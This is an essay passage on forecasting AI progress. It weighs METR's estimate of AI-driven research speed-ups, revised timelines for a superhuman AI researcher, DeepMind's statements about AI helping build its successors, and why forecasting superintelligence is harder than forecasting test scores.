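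METR's figures quickly changed some forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. Less than three months later, they and their colleagues interpreted the figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All of them now consider a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027.

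This is evidence both that progress is faster than they thought and that their model is unreliable. Several of their new estimates extend the same recent trend, so they don't confirm one another. If the speed-up is really a factor of 1.4 and 80% of it is due to AI, then AI contributes a factor of only about 1.3.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in improving its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that this help includes designing, training and debugging those successors.

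Both statements could be true. If research gets harder as fast as AI speeds it up, AI can be responsible for much of the progress while the pace stays the same. In a similar case, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The future pace depends on which of these effects grows faster. Suppose AI's ability to do research doubles in the coming year. The first five doublings would take just under two years if each took half as long as the one before, about four years if each took nine-tenths as long, and about six years if each took a tenth longer. A year of noisy data from one company isn't enough to reliably distinguish the last two cases. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Genewein and colleagues expect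 such growth to level off eventually, as it usually does in nature, but nobody knows when.

### From test scores to superintelligence

People who forecast test scores well may still be poor at forecasting when superintelligence will arrive. Test scores stop at 100%, and the questions usually have answers that people already know. Forecasters therefore can't extrapolate from a score of 94% on FrontierMath to the date when an AI's answers will surpass a whole field's work over ten years.

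In mathematics, AI moved quickly from solving hard problems with known answers to having new ideas. Todd had expected a larger gap between the two, which was one reason his forecast was so wrong. This should make people less confident that AI discoveries in other subjects are far off. But most other subjects have nothing comparable to the proof checkers in mathematics, so the quick progress may not carry over to them. METR's estimate may not carry over either, since it covers well-specified tasks.

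Forecasters of test scores also find out quickly when they are wrong. Todd noticed his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were better. Nobody can practice forecasting the arrival of superintelligence this way, because it will happen at most once.

The AI forecasters that now match professionals may not help much either. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that their record comes from ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and that researchers still need to learn how far the skill extends to unusual ones, such as what will happen if some other event happens first. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are conditional in this way, because Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also argue that companies and governments should slow it, and if that happens, nobody will be able to tell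 whether the forecasts were right.
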